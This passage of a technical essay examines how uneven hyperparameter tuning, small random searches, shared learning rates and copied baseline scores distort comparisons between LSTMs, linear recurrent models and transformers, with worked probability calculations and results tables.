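Researchers sometimes tune a model carefully on one dataset and then use the same settings on another. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers reused Penn Treebank settings on WikiText-2 because it is only about twice the size. To measure how much this hurt performance, Melis and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs on WikiText-2 with the settings they had found for Penn Treebank and with settings tuned for WikiText-2.

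| WikiText-2 test perplexity | 10M parameters | 24M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, settings from Penn Treebank | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| LSTM, its own settings | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| NAS cell, its own settings | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network, its own settings | 79.5 | 75.6 |

Borrowed settings worsened the LSTM's score by 14.1 points at 10 million parameters and by 10.4 points at 24 million. The LSTM was clearly the best of the three designs at both sizes when it had its own settings, but with borrowed ones it would have been the worst at the smaller size and roughly level with the highway network at the larger. Tuning only the new model on WikiText-2 could therefore have made either of the weaker designs look much better than the LSTM.

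WikiText-2's larger vocabulary probably accounts for part of the penalty. If each word vector has 200 entries, Penn Treebank's 10,000 words take up 2 million parameters and WikiText-2's 33,278 words take up 6.7 million. A budget of 10 million then leaves 8 million for the rest of the model on Penn Treebank and 3.3 million on WikiText-2, so a split that works well on the first can be a poor choice on the second. In line with this, the projection that saves parameters on word vectors helped the shallow models by 10 to 18 points on WikiText-2, far more than on Penn Treebank.

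Using the same settings on different datasets doesn't have to hurt results this much. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently showed that a plain LSTM could beat the newer designs. They chose their settings by trial and error and used nearly the same ones for Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Their model, the AWD-LSTM, reached perplexities of 57.3 and 65.8 respectively, about as good as those of the individually tuned LSTMs.

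"Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models" made two useful changes to its Penn Treebank settings for WikiText-2. It raised the dropout rate on word vectors from 0.4 to 0.65 to suit the larger vocabulary, and it doubled the batch size. It also kept the layers the same width and let the model grow from 24 to 33 million parameters. The additional words account for almost exactly those 9 million extra parameters, so the recurrent layers didn't have to shrink.

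Leaving out a regularization method can raise perplexity as much as choosing the wrong rate. At each training step, the AWD-LSTM zeroes a random half of the weights that carry its state forward. When Merity and colleagues removed only this method, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 68.9 on Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 74.9 on WikiText-2. Stronger dropout elsewhere might have offset some of the increase, but an LSTM baseline without this kind of regularization would have looked about as weak as the one published a year earlier.

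The same omission can also hurt one design much more than another. Melis and colleagues removed variational dropout, which drops the same parts of the state at every position in a stretch of text. With 10 million parameters, the one-layer LSTM got worse by 1.6 points and the highway network by 8.2, so using the same recipe for both would not have made the comparison fair.

How good a transformer looks on Penn Treebank also depends on the strength of the LSTM baseline. Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 54.5 with 24 million parameters. That is 14.5 points lower than the 69.0 published for a 28-million-parameter LSTM in 2016, but only 3.8 points lower than the tuned LSTM of 2017. By 2019, Melis and colleagues had a plain LSTM with 24 million parameters at 54.6, almost the same as Transformer-XL. Better tuning explains only some of the LSTM's progress, since the 2019 model also used longer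 gradient windows and weight averaging. Melis and colleagues did not retrain Transformer-XL, which might have improved with the same effort.

### An attention comparison with an untuned control

The comparisons so far change the whole architecture. In an ablation, researchers instead remove one component and measure how much worse the model gets. This looks more controlled because only one component changes, but settings left unchanged may suit only the complete model.

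In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, for example, Merity (2019) wanted to show that LSTMs could still compete with transformers. The paper's model, the SHA-RNN, combines four LSTM layers with large feed-forward layers and a simplified form of attention. The smaller version has a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) in only one layer, whereas transformers typically have many heads in every layer. Another version has one head in each of the four layers, and a third has no attention. The table shows their enwik8 scores, along with those of two other LSTMs of similar size.

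| Model | Parameters | Validation (bpc) | Test (bpc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-RNN without attention | 51M | 1.312 | 1.330 |
| SHA-RNN, one attention head | 52M | 1.100 | 1.076 |
| SHA-RNN, one head per layer | 54M | 1.096 | 1.068 |
| AWD-LSTM, 2018 | 47M | not listed | 1.232 |
| Tuned LSTM, 2019 | 48M | 1.182 | 1.195 |

Adding a single attention head to the SHA-RNN improved its test score by 0.254 bpc, a large gain for about a million extra parameters, but some of that gain may reflect a lack of tuning. Merity states in a caption that the other two versions used the four-head model's settings "with zero tuning". Without attention, the SHA-RNN scored 0.098 bpc worse than the AWD-LSTM, the older model it upgrades, which also suggests that its settings were poor.

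The tuned LSTM from the 2019 Mogrifier study scored 0.135 better than the attention-free SHA-RNN, which gives a rough idea of how much tuning the baseline matters. Using the tuned LSTM as the control would reduce attention's apparent gain by 53%, from 0.254 to 0.119. On the validation text, the weak control could account for 61% of the apparent gain, which would fall from 0.212 to 0.082.

Those percentages don't measure the effect of tuning alone, because the two LSTMs differ in other ways:

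| | SHA-RNN | Tuned LSTM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 25 | 29 |
| Optimizer | a modified version of LAMB | Adam |
| Gradient window | 1,024 characters | 500 characters |
| Sequences per batch | 8 or 16 | 128 |
| Dropout rates | 0 or 0.1 | tuned, up to 0.25 |
| Weight averaging | none mentioned | yes |
| Feed-forward layers | yes | no |

The optimizer may be especially important. Merity found that ordinary LAMB appeared not to converge on models like the SHA-RNN unless they had residual connections, and had to modify it. The modified optimizer worked for the version with attention but may have worked less well for the version without attention.

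The correction could also be too large. Merity did very little tuning of any version, so the models with attention were probably undertuned too. If better settings improved the single-head model by 0.05 bpc, attention's gain over the tuned LSTM would rise from 0.119 to 0.169. It seems safe to conclude that attention helped on enwik8, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit was closer to 0.1 or 0.25 bpc.

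Merity skipped the tuning because nearly everything ran on a single graphics processor, where each epoch of the four-head model took 67 minutes. A 25-epoch run therefore took about 28 hours, and a search of 1,500 trials would have taken almost five years. Although the paper was meant to defend the LSTM, its untuned control made attention look more important than it was.

### One learning rate for different architectures

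Comparisons of linear recurrent models with transformers often use the same values for most settings. This can distort the results, because the two architectures may need different learning rates.

Some of the strongest evidence against linear recurrent models comes from associative recall. In this artificial task, the model reads a list of pairs, such as K 4, B 9, T 2, and then must give the values for several of the keys. A language model does something similar when it repeats a name from earlier in a text. *Zoology* (2023) compared a transformer with Liquid S4, a linear recurrent model, on ordinary text. On words that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair, the transformer's perplexity was 2.32 and Liquid S4's was 22.75. On all other words, the transformer's was 14.04 and Liquid S4's was 16.42.

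*Zoology* also proves that a recurrent model's state must grow with the number of pairs it has to recall. Attention doesn't have this limit because it can access the pairs directly. In experiments, recurrent models seemed to reach the limit early and to fail unless they were about as wide as the sequence was long.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *When recalling in-context, Transformers are not SSMs*, suspected that many of these models had failed because of their learning rates. They trained models with widths from 64 to 2,048 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens containing 4 to 64 pairs. They ran each configuration with three seeds and compared the learning rates used in *Zoology* with a finer grid.

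The finer grid generally improved the recurrent models, and Mamba, a linear recurrent model whose decay rates depend on the input, improved the most. Mamba recalled almost nothing at most learning rates, but its accuracy was nearly perfect in a narrow range that the coarser grid could miss entirely. With a suitable rate, it solved the task on sequences far longer than its model width. The two-layer transformer solved the task at a wide range of learning rates, so the coarser grid didn't hurt its results.

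This is consistent with the proof in *Zoology*. A fixed-size state will still run out of room if the list of pairs is long enough, but Mamba hadn't reached that point in the earlier tests. Hyena, which combines tokens through long convolutions, also worked only in a narrow range of learning rates, but at small widths it remained well behind attention even when tuned.

Mamba was just as sensitive when copying a string of text, and here the shape of the model mattered too. With 12 layers and 80 million parameters, its accuracy was 0%. Okpekpe and Orvieto then tried two ways of enlarging it to 150 million parameters, the size of a transformer that copied perfectly. Doubling the number of layers raised Mamba's accuracy only to 16%, but widening the original 12 layers raised it to 100%. A researcher who matched the parameter counts by adding layers would have concluded that Mamba can't copy.

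The opposite choice handicaps attention. A one-layer transformer failed at recall no matter how wide it was. In one comparison, its accuracy was 2%, while a one-layer Mamba reached 99%. Depth and width are settings too, and giving both models the same shape can put one of them at a disadvantage.

Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest an explanation for Mamba's sensitivity. In a linear recurrent model with the update $v_t=a_t v_{t-1}+b_t$, the influence of an early token on the state at position $t$ shrinks by every decay factor in between:

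$$\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial b_j}=a_t\,a_{t-1}\cdots a_{j+1}$$

If each decay factor is 0.95, only about 0.0035% of a token's influence is left after 200 tokens. The gradient shrinks by the same amount, so the model gets very little signal that it should have remembered the token. It first has to learn decay factors close to one, and it may fail to do so at many learning rates.

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, avoids this general decay. It stores associations in a matrix $W$, and updates it with the current key $k$, value $v$ and writing strength $\beta$:

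$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

If the key has length one, the first term removes a share $\beta_t$ of what the matrix has stored under that key. Anything stored under perpendicular keys is unchanged, however many tokens go by. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet was about as robust to the learning rate as the transformer, which fits their explanation, but they tested DeltaNet only with one layer and widths up to 256.

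All of this concerns artificial tasks, but *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary language modeling. It compares a transformer with DeltaNet and three of its descendants, all with about 350 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate that fades the whole memory, Kimi Delta Attention fades different parts at different rates, and Gated DeltaNet-2 separates erasing from writing. The paper tests each linear design both as a pure stack and as a hybrid, where typically every third layer uses ordinary attention.

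Before interpreting their results, Cerruti and colleagues tested several learning rates in short runs of 2,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. These runs used hybrid stacks for the linear designs. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet did best at about 0.001, while the transformer did best at 0.0003. With Muon, a newer optimizer, the best rates were all close to 0.0003. Cerruti and colleagues concluded that a single default rate can distort comparisons between architectures, since a model may do badly only because the rate doesn't suit it.

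The final validation losses of the 15-billion-token runs were:

| Architecture | AdamW, pure | AdamW, hybrid | Muon, pure | Muon, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.413 | – | 2.349 | – |
| DeltaNet | 2.382 | 2.348 | 2.334 | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.433 | 2.356 | 2.397 | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.347 | 2.328 | 2.290 | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.452 | 2.379 | 2.415 | 2.345 |

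With AdamW, the pure Gated DeltaNet's loss was 0.020 higher than the transformer's. But its default learning rate was 0.0003, which was the transformer's best rate in the short runs and less than a third of Gated DeltaNet's best. A higher rate might have lowered its loss, though this is far from certain, since the best rate for a short run of a hybrid model may not be the best for a pure model that trains 15 times as long. With Muon, the default rate was close to the best one from the short runs, yet the pure Gated DeltaNet trailed by even more, 0.048, so it may really be the weaker model at this size.

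The choice of optimizer matters more than many architectural differences. Muon improved the transformer by 0.064. If a paper had trained the pure Gated DeltaNet with Muon but its transformer baseline with AdamW, the recurrent model would have appeared to win by 0.016. Pure DeltaNet beat the transformer by 0.031 when both used AdamW and by 0.015 when both used Muon, but it would have lost by 0.033 if only the transformer had used Muon.

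The lead of the hybrid Kimi Delta Attention is harder to attribute to poor settings because it was similar with both optimizers, at 0.085 with AdamW and 0.076 with Muon. However, each figure comes from a single run per model, and Cerruti and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from differences below roughly 0.001 to 0.01.

Their larger runs show a ranking that depends entirely on the learning rate. They trained DeltaNet models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, as pure and hybrid stacks, at two learning rates:

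| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | Learning rate 0.00036 | Learning rate 0.00015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with attention layers | 2.066 | 2.109 |
| Pure recurrent | 2.085 | 2.063 |

Adding attention layers improved the loss by 0.019 at the higher rate and worsened it by 0.046 at the lower rate. When each stack uses the better of its two rates, their losses differ by 0.003, which is too small to mean anything. A researcher who had tested both stacks at only one of these rates would have reported a winner.

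An unsuitable learning rate can also raise the loss far more than any choice of architecture in these tables. A hybrid DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters finished with a loss of 1.955 at learning rates of both 0.00015 and 0.0003, but 2.332 at 0.0005.

The two studies seem to disagree about which architecture is more sensitive to tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba and Hyena needed careful tuning, while attention worked almost regardless. Cerruti and colleagues found that the transformer depended most on the learning rate and that the linear models were more forgiving, especially at higher rates. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. The only linear models Cerruti and colleagues tested were DeltaNet and its descendants, and Okpekpe and Orvieto had also found DeltaNet robust. Also, the linear models in the short language-modeling runs were hybrids, so those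 runs partly measured how attention layers behave.

The tasks also differ in how sensitive they are to the learning rate. A model either learns to recall pairs or it doesn't, so a slightly wrong learning rate can take accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In language modeling, the same error might raise the loss by a few hundredths, because most words don't depend on recalling a pair. A coarse grid of learning rates is therefore most likely to hurt Mamba-like models on recall tests. In language modeling, a shared learning rate can hurt either side, and a default of 0.001 would probably have put Cerruti and colleagues' transformer at a disadvantage.

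## Small searches and random sampling of settings

A comparison can be unfair even when researchers tune both models, because they report the best score their search found, and a longer search usually finds a better one. Melis chose the settings of the 2022 Mogrifier from 60 random candidates, while the 2017 study spent about 1,500 trials on a single LSTM. Sixty random trials are plenty by one common calculation and hundreds of times too few by another. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they make different assumptions about how rare good settings are.

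### How a search picks its trials

In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. If setting $k$ has $m_k$ values, the number of trials is the product

$$S=m_1\times m_2\times\dots\times m_K$$

Three learning rates, three dropout rates and three weight decays take 27 runs. Three more settings with three values each raise that to 729.

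In a random search, the researcher chooses a range for each setting, draws a new value for every setting in each trial, and keeps the combination with the best validation score. If the learning rate can range from 0.00001 to 0.1, uniform draws put 90% of the trials above 0.01. Researchers therefore usually draw its logarithm uniformly, which gives each factor of ten an equal share of the trials.

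In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) explain why random draws tend to beat a grid. If only one of two settings affects the score, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of that setting in nine trials, while nine random trials test nine. Random trials are also independent, so a researcher can stop early, add more later or ignore a run that crashed. In one experiment, Bergstra and Bengio randomly drew values for 32 settings of deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network. On five of seven image datasets, this did at least as well as an earlier team's careful mixture of manual and grid search.

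A model-based tuner such as Vizier instead uses the results so far to choose each new trial. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* tested two such methods alongside random search and found that automated searches could beat manual tuning. A model-based tuner's trials depend on one another, so the formulas below apply only to random search.

### The chance of drawing good settings

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the search range counts as good. One random draw misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one draw is good is therefore

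$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.05$ and $n=60$, this gives $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, which makes 60 trials look like plenty. Ten draws give only about 40%.

However, the top 5% is a rank within the chosen ranges, so settings in it can still score much worse than the best ones. If nearly all settings in those ranges are bad, even the top 5% may be mediocre.

Melis and colleagues give some idea of how small the good region can be. For a four-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank, they narrowed each setting to between 15% and 25% of its full range, around the best value. The vast majority of combinations inside these limits scored within 3.0 perplexity points of the best, and results got worse quickly when they widened the limits. If the good region covers a fifth of the range in each of six settings, a random draw lands in it with probability

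$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^6=\frac{1}{15{,}625}$$

Sixty draws then have a 0.4% chance of success, and a 95% chance would take about 46,800 draws. These figures depend heavily on the width of the region. If it covers 25% of each range, one draw in 4,096 succeeds on average, and if it covers 15%, roughly one in 88,000 does. Even a successful draw could be up to 3.0 points from the best score, three times the gap that Melis and colleagues treat as robust.

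They used a similar count to argue that a grid search would have been much less efficient than their tuner, but printed it incorrectly. A grid with five values for each of six settings has $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. The paper gives $6^5$, "nearly 8000", the count for five settings with six values each. The correct count strengthens their argument, since a grid would have needed about ten times as many trials as the tuner's 1,500, rather than five times.

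The calculation assumes that all six settings matter equally, and Bergstra and Bengio found that this is rarely so. On most of their datasets, only a few settings had much effect, although which ones mattered varied from dataset to dataset. A random search is as efficient as if it varied only the settings that matter, because the values of the others make no difference. If a fifth of the range is good for each setting that matters, the chances are:

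| Settings that matter | Share of draws that are good | Chance with 10 draws | Chance with 60 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 34% | 91% | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 8% | 38% | 373 |
| 4 | 1 in 625 | 2% | 9% | 1,871 |
| 6 | 1 in 15,625 | 0.06% | 0.4% | about 46,800 |

Sixty trials are therefore nearly enough with two important settings and far too few with four.

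Some evidence suggests that LSTMs are relatively easy to tune. *LSTM* (2015) found that the learning rate always accounted for more than two-thirds of the variance in LSTM scores across settings. But much of the variance across a wide range probably comes from learning rates that ruin training, and comparisons between models depend on small differences among the good runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 bpc and the learning rate explains two-thirds of the variance, the other settings still produce a standard deviation of 0.017 bpc, which is larger than the 0.011 bpc gap between the best small Mogrifier and Transformer-XL.

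### How quickly the shortfall shrinks

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, looked only at the region near the best settings. There, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from the optimum, so settings within $\delta$ of the best loss lie within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. If $\gamma$ directions in the space of settings affect the loss, the volume of that region is proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. The probability that a random draw scores within $\delta$ of the best loss $\alpha$ is then

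$$P(Y\le\alpha+\delta)\propto\delta^{\gamma/2}$$

They call $\gamma$ the effective number of hyperparameters. To test the formula, they trained a transformer with 33 million parameters under 1,024 random combinations of six settings. After they added normally distributed noise to account for the effect of the seed, the formula fit the best 44% of the runs well.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, leaving seed noise aside, the average shortfall after $n$ trials is proportional to $n^{-2/\gamma}$ once $n$ is large, where $\gamma$ is the number of settings that effectively matter. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many trials when $\gamma$ is 2, four times as many when it is 4, and eight times as many when it is 6. In their example, a search with two effective settings takes 100 trials to reach a certain shortfall, while a search with one would take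 about 14 and a search with three about 860.

They also found that small transformers are harder to tune than large ones. For each trial, they drew seven settings at random from wide ranges, and they counted how many trials came within 0.1 bpc of the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of ten trials gets that close is therefore 56% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. The effective number of settings also fell towards one as the models grew.

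Researchers usually run preliminary comparisons on small models, which need the most tuning. Lourie and colleagues tried to fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with model size and data, to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't see any regular pattern with 4 or 16 tuning trials per model size. A pattern appeared with 64 trials, and the fit became accurate with 256.

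These results may be too optimistic for the older benchmarks. The transformers were trained on fresh web text and their developers didn't tune dropout, whereas a recurrent model trained for 200 passes over enwik8 depends heavily on regularization. Coming within 0.1 bpc of the best loss also doesn't settle a comparison, because the gap between the 2019 Mogrifier and Transformer-XL is only 0.086 bpc.

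### The expected best score after n trials

A researcher who has run a random search can estimate how well a smaller one would have done. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting this estimate for every number of trials up to the number actually run. The resulting graph is called a tuning curve. The paper's formula is for accuracy, where higher is better, but is easy to adapt to losses.

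Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one random trial has a loss of $y$ or lower. The best of $n$ trials, $T_n$, is above $y$ only if every trial is, so

$$P(T_n>y)=\left(1-F(y)\right)^n$$

Nobody knows $F$, so Card and colleagues replace it with the fraction of recorded trials at or below each score. Sort the $B$ recorded losses from best to worst as $y_{(1)},\dots,y_{(B)}$. If someone draws $n$ of them with replacement, the $i$-th loss is the best one drawn when all $n$ draws rank $i$ or worse, but not all of them rank $i+1$ or worse. The estimate is therefore

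$$\hat E[T_n]=\sum_{i=1}^{B}y_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{B-i+1}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{B-i}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

Suppose three trials scored 1.10, 1.12 and 1.20 bpc. For a search of two trials, these losses get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the expected best score is 1.118 bpc.

Tuning curves can cross. Card and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network with more. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same models and data by choosing different search sizes. This reversal is not visible from the best accuracies after all 50 trials alone, which were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural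 network.

Card and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published results. A 2018 paper had proposed a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared it with several baselines. In random searches over similar ranges, matching the published score took about 20 trials for the new model but only 2 for the weakest baseline, which counts shared words. All the models improved substantially with larger searches, and their ranking changed with the number of trials. The evidence of uneven tuning is indirect, because Card and colleagues had to guess the original ranges, but it fits the pattern of undertuned baselines.

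### A dispute about bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that, on average, this estimate makes a model look worse than it is. Drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice, so a simulated search of $n$ trials often contains fewer than $n$ different ones. Their unbiased alternative averages the best score over every set of $n$ different trials. In the three-trial example, the possible pairs have best scores of 1.10, 1.10 and 1.12, so the unbiased estimate is 1.107 instead of 1.118.

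The bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues tuned an LSTM and a simpler feed-forward network to classify news articles. They then fitted smooth distributions to the results, which let them simulate many searches and know the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but performed better after enough trials. With 25 recorded trials per model, the average biased estimate wrongly put the simpler network ahead for searches of 20 to 25 trials.

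In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that their 2019 estimate is biased but replied that the unbiased one varies more from search to search. In their simulations, the 2019 estimate had a lower average squared error than the unbiased one. They then ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model, and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of them at random. The unbiased estimate picked the worse model more often than the biased ones did.

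That test compares the estimates at the full number of recorded trials, where the unbiased estimate is the best score in the sample. The 2019 estimate gives the best trial only about 64% of the weight and the rest to lower-scoring trials, which makes it less sensitive to one lucky run. The reply is therefore also evidence against the usual practice of comparing two best scores.

The 2019 estimate seems reasonable when both models have had the same number of trials, since its bias then affects both and partly cancels. It is less suitable when the numbers differ, because the bias is larger for the model with fewer recorded trials.

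### How uncertain a tuning curve is

Neither estimate indicates when there are too few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the news-classification data, and the LSTM eventually overtook the simpler network in only one of them. Within each sample, both estimates agreed on the overall conclusion, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

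Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling the recorded trials many times to see how much the result varies. It works badly here because no resample can contain a better score than the best one recorded. Tang and colleagues found that, for a search of 20 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

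Lourie and colleagues' 2023 method instead puts limits on the share of settings that would beat each recorded score. For example, on average 1 in 61 settings would beat the best of 60 random trials, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 6%. The method applies the same reasoning to the other scores and widens the limits so that they all hold at once. The formula for $T_n$ then converts these limits into a band around the whole tuning curve. The bands don't assume any particular shape for the score distribution, but their coverage is exact only if the distribution is continuous.

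These bands take many trials. In experiments that adapted DeBERTaV3, a transformer, to a sentence-comparison task, a band with 80% confidence needed about 6.25 times as many trials as the search size. Limits on the outcome of a 10-trial search would take about 63 trials, and limits on a 60-trial search would take 375. The 2025 method needs fewer because it assumes the quadratic shape near the optimum, but it requires the researcher to judge by eye where the quadratic region begins. With 48 trials, the general bands were informative only up to a search size of about 8, while the quadratic bands extended past 48.

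### A false gap between two equally good models

Suppose a recurrent model and a transformer are equally good and equally easy to tune, so their scores across random settings follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.03 bpc. A researcher runs 10 trials of the recurrent model and 60 of the transformer, and reports the best score for each.

The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 60 is 2.32 better. The expected gap is

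$$(2.32-1.54)\times0.03\approx0.023\text{ bpc}$$

This false lead for the transformer is twice the gap between the best small Mogrifier and Transformer-XL. The transformer will also win 86% of comparisons. All 70 trials come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and 60 of them are transformer trials.

| Trials for the recurrent model | Expected false gap against 60 transformer trials (bpc) |
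|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.014 |
| 60 | 0.000 |

The top row represents a single baseline run with randomly drawn settings, which is worse than most published practice. Settings from an earlier paper will usually do better.

Tuning curves remove most of this gap by comparing both models at 10 trials. The expected gap is then zero with the unbiased estimate, but the 2019 estimate leaves about 0.006 bpc in the transformer's favour because its bias is larger for a model with only 10 recorded trials.

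The normal distribution probably exaggerates the problem, because it has no lower limit, so ever longer searches keep finding better scores. Real models have a best attainable loss. If the scores instead follow the quadratic formula across the whole range, with the same standard deviation of 0.03 and no seed noise, the false gap between 10 and 60 trials depends on the effective number of settings:

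| Effective number of settings | Expected false gap (bpc) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.020 |

A 10-trial search is therefore harmless if only the learning rate matters, but nearly as bad as the normal example if four settings matter.

Unequal searches don't invalidate every result. Card and colleagues point out that if the model with the smaller search wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. This would apply if a new model beat the 1,500-trial LSTM after 50 trials. If the new model lost, the reason could be the architecture, the smaller search or both.

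### What equal numbers of trials leave unequal

Two models given 60 trials each can still get unequal searches, because the search ranges may suit one model better. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017) gives the example of a model that needs a learning rate between 0.01 and 0.1. If the researcher draws uniformly between 0 and 1, over 90% of the trials fail. Sixty trials then include only about five useful ones, and ten trials have a 39% chance of including none. If a rival model's range covered only learning rates that work, all 60 of its trials would be useful.

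This can easily happen when researchers centre the ranges on values known to suit one architecture. For example, a narrow range around the learning rate that suited Cerruti and colleagues' transformer could exclude the best settings for their DeltaNet hybrids. Very wide ranges for both architectures avoid this but waste more trials on the model with the narrower range of workable settings, which was Mamba in the recall experiments.

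Earlier research on a model also affects the ranges searched for its settings. Card and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully account for the experience used to narrow the ranges for popular models. In 2019 that experience favoured the LSTM over most new designs, and today it favours the transformer. Readers can rarely check the ranges, because only 8% of the 50 papers that Card and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference reported them, and only 10% reported the number of trials.

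A second imbalance arises when one model has more settings to tune. Multi-layer LSTMs in the 2017 study had an extra dropout rate, for connections between layers. If an extra setting matters and only a fifth of its range is good, good combinations become five times rarer, so 60 trials are about as likely to find one as 12 trials would be without that setting. Leaving the extra setting at a default value avoids this but worsens results if the default is poor. With a small search, using the default can still be better than tuning. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and colleagues found weak evidence that fixing the number of epochs at its usual value beat tuning it, once they had accounted for the extra training in longer runs.

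Models with the same list of settings can also differ in how hard they are to tune. Lourie and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers that differ only in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the values inside the network at a steady scale. The original design normalizes after adding each block's output to its input, while the now standard design normalizes before each block. Lourie and colleagues considered the original design much harder to tune, so they gave it about 512 trials at each of the two smaller sizes, against 128 for the standard one, and still thought it would benefit from more tuning. Giving both designs 128 trials would have looked fairer but would probably have understated the original design's performance even more.

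A small search can disadvantage different architectures, depending on which models are compared. It is likely to hurt an LSTM with several dropout rates on a small dataset and Mamba on recall tasks, but it may hurt DeltaNet no more than it hurts a transformer.

The last problem is that lucky seeds help the longer search more. If every combination of settings were equally good and reruns varied with a standard deviation of 0.005 bpc, the best of 10 trials would look 0.008 bpc better than the model is, and the best of 60 would look 0.012 better, so the longer search would gain 0.004 without finding better settings.

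Luck also accounts for more of the winner's lead as a search goes on. Lourie and colleagues (2025) retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of several settings and found that the spread between reruns was about constant among the better settings. The differences between good settings shrink as the search continues, so their ranking depends increasingly on the random seed.

Choosing the winner on a limited validation set introduces a related kind of luck. Bergstra and Bengio reduced it by averaging the test scores of all the trials, weighting each by the probability that it was the best. The resulting score is usually slightly worse than the apparent winner's. Averaging doesn't correct for lucky seeds, which can improve the validation and test scores together, but retraining the chosen settings with new seeds does.

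## Scores copied from earlier papers

Researchers rarely train every model in a results table. They train their own model and perhaps one baseline, and copy the other scores from earlier papers. A copied score depends partly on how long another team trained its model, how thoroughly it searched for good hyperparameters, and how lucky the run was, and the table shows none of these.

### How a results table comes together

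*Transformer-XL* compares eleven models on enwik8. Its developers trained three of them and copied the other eight scores. The table gives only each model's name, size and score, so readers can't tell how long each model trained, how many settings its developers tried or whose code they ran.

A score's description can also change as papers copy it. *Transformer-XL* and the 2018 analysis by Merity and colleagues both list two scores for a gated convolutional network on WikiText-103, 44.9 and 37.2. The 2018 analysis labels them by hardware, as results from one graphics processor and from four. *Transformer-XL* labels them by network, as GCNN-8 and GCNN-14, where the number gives the depth. Readers could therefore attribute the 7.7-point difference to more computation or to a deeper network, depending on which table they read.

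Differences in preprocessing are just as easy to miss. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports WikiText-103 test perplexities of 41.8 for an LSTM and 40.6 for a transformer. The LSTM's vocabulary has 267,735 whole words, while the transformer's has 28,439 word pieces. If the transformer's perplexity is per piece, as is usual, and the text averages 1.2 pieces per word, its perplexity per word would be $40.6^{1.2}$, or about 85. Copying both reported numbers into one column could therefore make a large difference look like a near tie.

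Many papers report several scores for one model, and whoever copies them has to pick one. On Penn Treebank, Transformer-XL's perplexity of 54.5 (lower is better) beats an LSTM with an enlarged output layer if the copied score is 55.97. It narrowly loses if the copied score is 54.44, which the same LSTM reached after a second round of training. The Transformer-XL paper reports both scores and claims a record only among models without the second round.

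NLP-progress is less consistent. Its Penn Treebank list gives 50.1 for the 2019 Mogrifier, with predictions averaged over 200 random dropout patterns, and 47.9 for the 2022 Mogrifier, without averaging. The 2019 model scored 51.0 without averaging, so the real improvement was 3.1 points, not the 2.2 between the listed scores.

### Three LSTM scores on enwik8

A paper that compares a transformer with "the LSTM" on enwik8 can cite any of at least three published scores for models of nearly the same size. The last column shows how much worse each score is than the 41-million-parameter Transformer-XL's 1.06.

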